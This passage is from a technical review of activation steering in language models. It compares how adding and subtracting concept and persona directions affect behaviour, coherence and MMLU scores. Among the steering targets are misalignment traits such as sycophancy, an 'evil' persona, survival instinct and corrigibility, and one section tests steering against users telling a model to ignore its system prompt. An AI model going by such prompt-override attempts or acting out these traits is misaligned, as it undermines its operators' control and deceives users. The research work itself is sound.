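| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.912 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.940 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

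RePS improved addition in all six settings, but it improved suppression only in the two Gemma 3 models. In the Gemma 2 models, vectors never trained for the negative sign suppressed concepts slightly better than RePS vectors did. The system prompt outperformed both kinds of vector in every case.

The ranking changed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test used 20 simple rules, such as including a telephone number, and RePS beat the one-sign method in five of six settings. In Gemma 3 12B, RePS scored 0.870, the one-sign vector scored 0.728, and a system prompt scored at most 0.427.

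The scores for adding and suppressing can't be compared to measure asymmetry, because they come from different prompts and reward opposite outcomes. Each score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, instruction following and fluency. A vector that removes a concept completely gets the full 2 points for the concept rating, but if the other two ratings are 0.8, its overall score is only 1.0. A low suppression score can therefore result from poor instruction following or fluency, even when the vector suppresses the concept well.

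The gains in Gemma 3 suggest that the way researchers make a vector can limit subtraction, but the Gemma 2 results suggest that it isn't always the main limit. However, besides using the negative sign, RePS differs from the one-sign method by comparing pairs of responses and weighting them. Wu and colleagues also tested suppression with plain subtraction, although they had trained the vectors with one-sided ablation. A cleaner experiment would train RePS with and without the second margin, then add and subtract both vectors on the same prompts.

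## Fluency and side effects under each sign

Steering also damages a model's output, and the amount of damage often differs between adding and subtracting a direction. In Izawa and colleagues' persona experiments, adding a direction made answers incoherent sooner than subtracting it did. But on a knowledge test of Llama 2 13B, subtraction usually did more harm.

### Coherence in the persona experiments

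Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B along directions for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a defeatist one they call "loser". They tested the models on 20 new questions, using the system prompts from which they had computed the directions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they averaged the scores over five runs.

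Coherence eventually collapsed under both signs, but three standard tests mostly missed it:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where the text had fallen apart.
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly and later than coherence did.
- Perplexity, which here measures how badly the unsteered model predicts the steered text, rose about equally under both signs in Qwen. In Llama it rose more under addition, roughly in line with the loss of coherence.

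Perplexity may miss some of the damage because repetitive text is easy to predict. MMLU may miss it because a correct answer can be a single letter, which is too short to degenerate. However, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.30 between accuracy and coherence when both are scored on the same responses, in both an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Responses rated near 1 for coherence were accurate 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for responses rated 5.

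The judge's instructions reserve a coherence score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, so amplifying the hallucination persona lowers the score partly by definition. Izawa and colleagues also noticed that incoherent answers often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, so the judge could be penalizing an exaggerated style as well as confusion. Three human raters agreed with the judge on 91.7% of coherence comparisons, but every comparison paired an answer scored above 80 with one scored between 10 and 30, and all the answers showed the trait strongly. This agreement confirms that the judge can detect a severe collapse, but it doesn't test whether the judge is equally strict with amplified and suppressed text.

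Gangloff measured text quality without a judge, using the rise in the unsteered model's average negative log-probability per token. Up to a strength of 0.24, adding and subtracting mathematical concept vectors both raised it by at most 0.07, equivalent to a 7% drop in typical token probability. This agrees with the U-shaped curve of quality loss near zero. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Why Steering Works* that general competence peaks near a coefficient of zero and declines on both sides. At Gangloff's highest strengths, addition produced repeated connectives, while subtraction produced stray punctuation.

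### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues attribute the inequality to distance from the model's usual outputs. Adding an "evil" direction pushes the model toward text it almost never writes, while subtracting it pushes toward neutral answers. They did not measure this distance, and one of their results complicates the explanation. Subtracting the humor direction from the residual stream under prompts that asked for humor should bring the model back toward ordinary text, but it still badly damaged coherence.

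They also suspect that the residual stream is a poor place to steer because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a direction computed there contains a lot of noise unrelated to the persona. This could explain why steering damages text, but not why addition damages it more than subtraction, since c v and −c v contain the same amount of noise.

Their remedy is to steer closer to where the persona arises. They looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the persona direction, measuring each head's contribution by its dot product with the direction for the whole attention layer. The same three heads in each model stood out for nearly every persona: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Zeroing the strongest heads in Qwen sharply lowered the trait scores under persona prompts without lowering coherence or MMLU.

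The researchers compared places to steer by the average trait score that each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. They started from neutral prompts for addition and persona prompts for subtraction, so the scores for the two signs aren't directly comparable. The table averages the more conservative version of their score over the six personas. For subtraction, 100 means complete suppression.

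| Model and edit | Residual stream after the feed-forward block | Three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, addition | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen, subtraction | 72 | 88 |
| Llama, addition | 25 | 36 |
| Llama, subtraction | 49 | 92 |

On the less conservative version, steering at the three heads ranked first among five steering locations in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Llama's three exceptions were additions of the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Scores for addition also varied widely around their averages. In Qwen, steering at the three heads scored above 90 for the passionate persona but 2.3 for the evil one.

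The three heads may be specific to small models. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the researchers found similar heads spread over several layers.

### MMLU scores in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects while steering at layer 14. They reduced each question to two options, A and B, in random order, and recorded the average probability of the correct one. Without steering, this average was 0.63. The last two columns show the odd and even parts of the change, as defined earlier.

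| Behavior | After subtraction | After addition | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.025 | −0.015 |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.035 | −0.025 |
| Myopic reward | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Survival instinct | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.030 | −0.010 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.030 | −0.020 |
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.025 | −0.015 |

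Subtraction lowered the MMLU score for six of the seven behaviors, while addition left those six within 0.02 of the baseline. For refusal, addition lowered the score instead. Guessing would score 0.50 on this version of the test, so the drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance, although Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't significantly affect MMLU performance. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise.

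The even part is never positive, which suggests that steering with either sign does a little general damage. The odd part is larger in most rows, so most of the change in those rows depends on whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction.

The answer letters may contribute to both parts, since Panickssery and colleagues also used the letters A and B to compute their directions. Suppose a direction still contains some preference for A, and adding it raises the log-odds of A by 1 on every question. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.63, its probability rises to 0.82 when it is A and falls to 0.39 when it is B, for an average of 0.60. Subtracting the direction favors B and gives the same average. The score would fall by 0.03 under both signs, even though the model had lost no knowledge.

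A change in confidence could explain the odd part. If a model prefers the correct answer on 70% of questions and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, its score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If a direction for decisive answering raises that probability to 0.8, the score rises to 0.62 while accuracy stays at 70%. Izawa and colleagues scored the answers the model gave, so a change in confidence alone would not affect their MMLU results, which may partly explain why their scores changed so little.

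Steering can also lower a model's score on one test while raising it on another. Subtracting the sycophancy direction lowered the MMLU score to 0.58 but slightly raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

### Away from the default

Addition does more damage than subtraction in the persona results, but not in six of the seven rows above. A rule that might fit both sets of results is that steering does more damage when it moves the model away from its default behavior, whether by addition or subtraction.

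If the default means the model's usual behavior, the rule fits the personas but not Llama 2. On the behavior questions, Llama 2 13B had low baselines for AI coordination and survival instinct and a high baseline for refusal, so adding either of the first two directions or subtracting the refusal direction moves the model away from its usual behavior. In all three cases, the opposite sign lowered the MMLU score more, though the difference for AI coordination was only 0.01. The other four baselines are too close to the middle for a clear prediction.

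The rule works better if it refers to the model's normal range of activations. In the toy example, subtracting v from a component of 2 moves it outside that range, and so does adding v to a component of 8. This predicts that subtraction does more harm where the baseline is low and addition does more harm where it is high, as with survival instinct and refusal. It also fits the persona results if the starting prompt already induces the trait, but not if that prompt is neutral. An RWKV model wrote nonsense under plain ablation, which is another sign that unusual components harm the output.

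This remains a conjecture because the baselines come from questions about the behaviors, and the model's activations may have different components along each direction on MMLU questions. Researchers could test it by measuring those components on MMLU. A simpler explanation for the refusal result is that pushing the model toward refusing could interfere with answering exam questions.

Steering a model away from its default behavior does not always visibly damage the text. When Lu and colleagues steered models far from the default assistant, the text often became mystical and theatrical. This failure is very different from repeating connectives, and a coherence judge may or may not give it a lower score.

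### Small gains that depend on the sign

Weak steering sometimes improves a score it was not meant to affect. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such gains on MMLU when they added some concept directions to Gemma 2 2B at layer 20. When they reversed the directions, the gains disappeared or became losses.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the concept overlaps with something it uses to answer the questions. A general benefit from small disturbances would not explain the result, because both signs should then have helped. The same pattern appears in Llama 2, where adding either the myopic reward or the survival instinct direction raised the score by 0.02 and subtracting either one lowered it. The side effect of adding a direction is therefore a poor guide to the side effect of subtracting it, even at low strength.

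### Trait scores that rise and then fall

Damage to the text eventually lowers the behavior score too. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added directions for 50 behaviors to Llama 3.1 8B at coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression usually peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily. Impressions of public figures did poorly at every coefficient. Among the other behaviors, personality traits and misaligned behaviors declined earliest. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting ones, improved with stronger steering.

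Two example answers from Qwen2.5-7B in the persona study show how much the peak can vary. One is about recycling, under a prompt that asks for humor, and the other is about a missed deadline, under a prompt for the "loser" persona.

| Coefficient | Humor | Coherence | "Loser" | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
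| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a coefficient of 2.5, the recycling answer is mostly the word "like", and its humor score is 32 points below the baseline. Someone who tested only that coefficient would conclude that adding the humor direction reduces humor. If subtracting the direction produced the same incoherence, the low score would look like successful suppression.

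### Comparing the signs at equal coherence

Comparing the two signs at equal coefficients keeps the steering strength constant, but the loss of coherence can differ. The alternative is to set a minimum coherence score and, for each sign, use the coefficient that changes the behavior most without falling below that minimum. In an invented example, the baseline scores are 40 for the trait and 95 for coherence.

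| Coefficient | Trait when adding | Coherence | Trait when subtracting | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | 92 | 33 | 94 |
| 1 | 66 | 81 | 26 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 55 | 19 | 87 |
| 2 | 62 | 20 | 12 | 81 |

At a coefficient of 1, addition produces a gain of 26 and subtraction a loss of 14, so addition looks almost twice as strong. If coherence must stay at or above 80, the best coefficients are 1 for addition and 2 for subtraction, and the gain of 26 is slightly smaller than the loss of 28. At a coefficient of 2 for both signs, the loss is larger (28 against 22), but only because addition has made the text incoherent.

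The result also depends on the coherence limit. If a coherence of 50 is acceptable, addition can use a coefficient of 1.5, and its gain of 32 exceeds the loss of 28. Yang and colleagues avoid relying on a single limit by plotting the behavior score against side effects over the whole range of coefficients. Plotting a separate curve for each sign would do the same here.

Some studies choose coefficients by a quality limit. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses the coefficient that shifts behavior most while preserving fluency, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) connects the points of its steering curves only where the fluency score is above 4.0. *A Coin Flip Per Token* also found that steering fewer token positions usually does less damage and tends to allow a larger coefficient, so a fair comparison has to steer the same share of positions under both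 signs.

Comparing addition and subtraction at equal coherence is more useful for someone who wants to change a model's behavior and keep its text readable. Equal coefficients are better for studying the cause of the asymmetry, because both signs then initially move the activation the same distance from its original value. If the coefficients are small enough to leave coherence almost intact under both signs, one experiment can serve both purposes.
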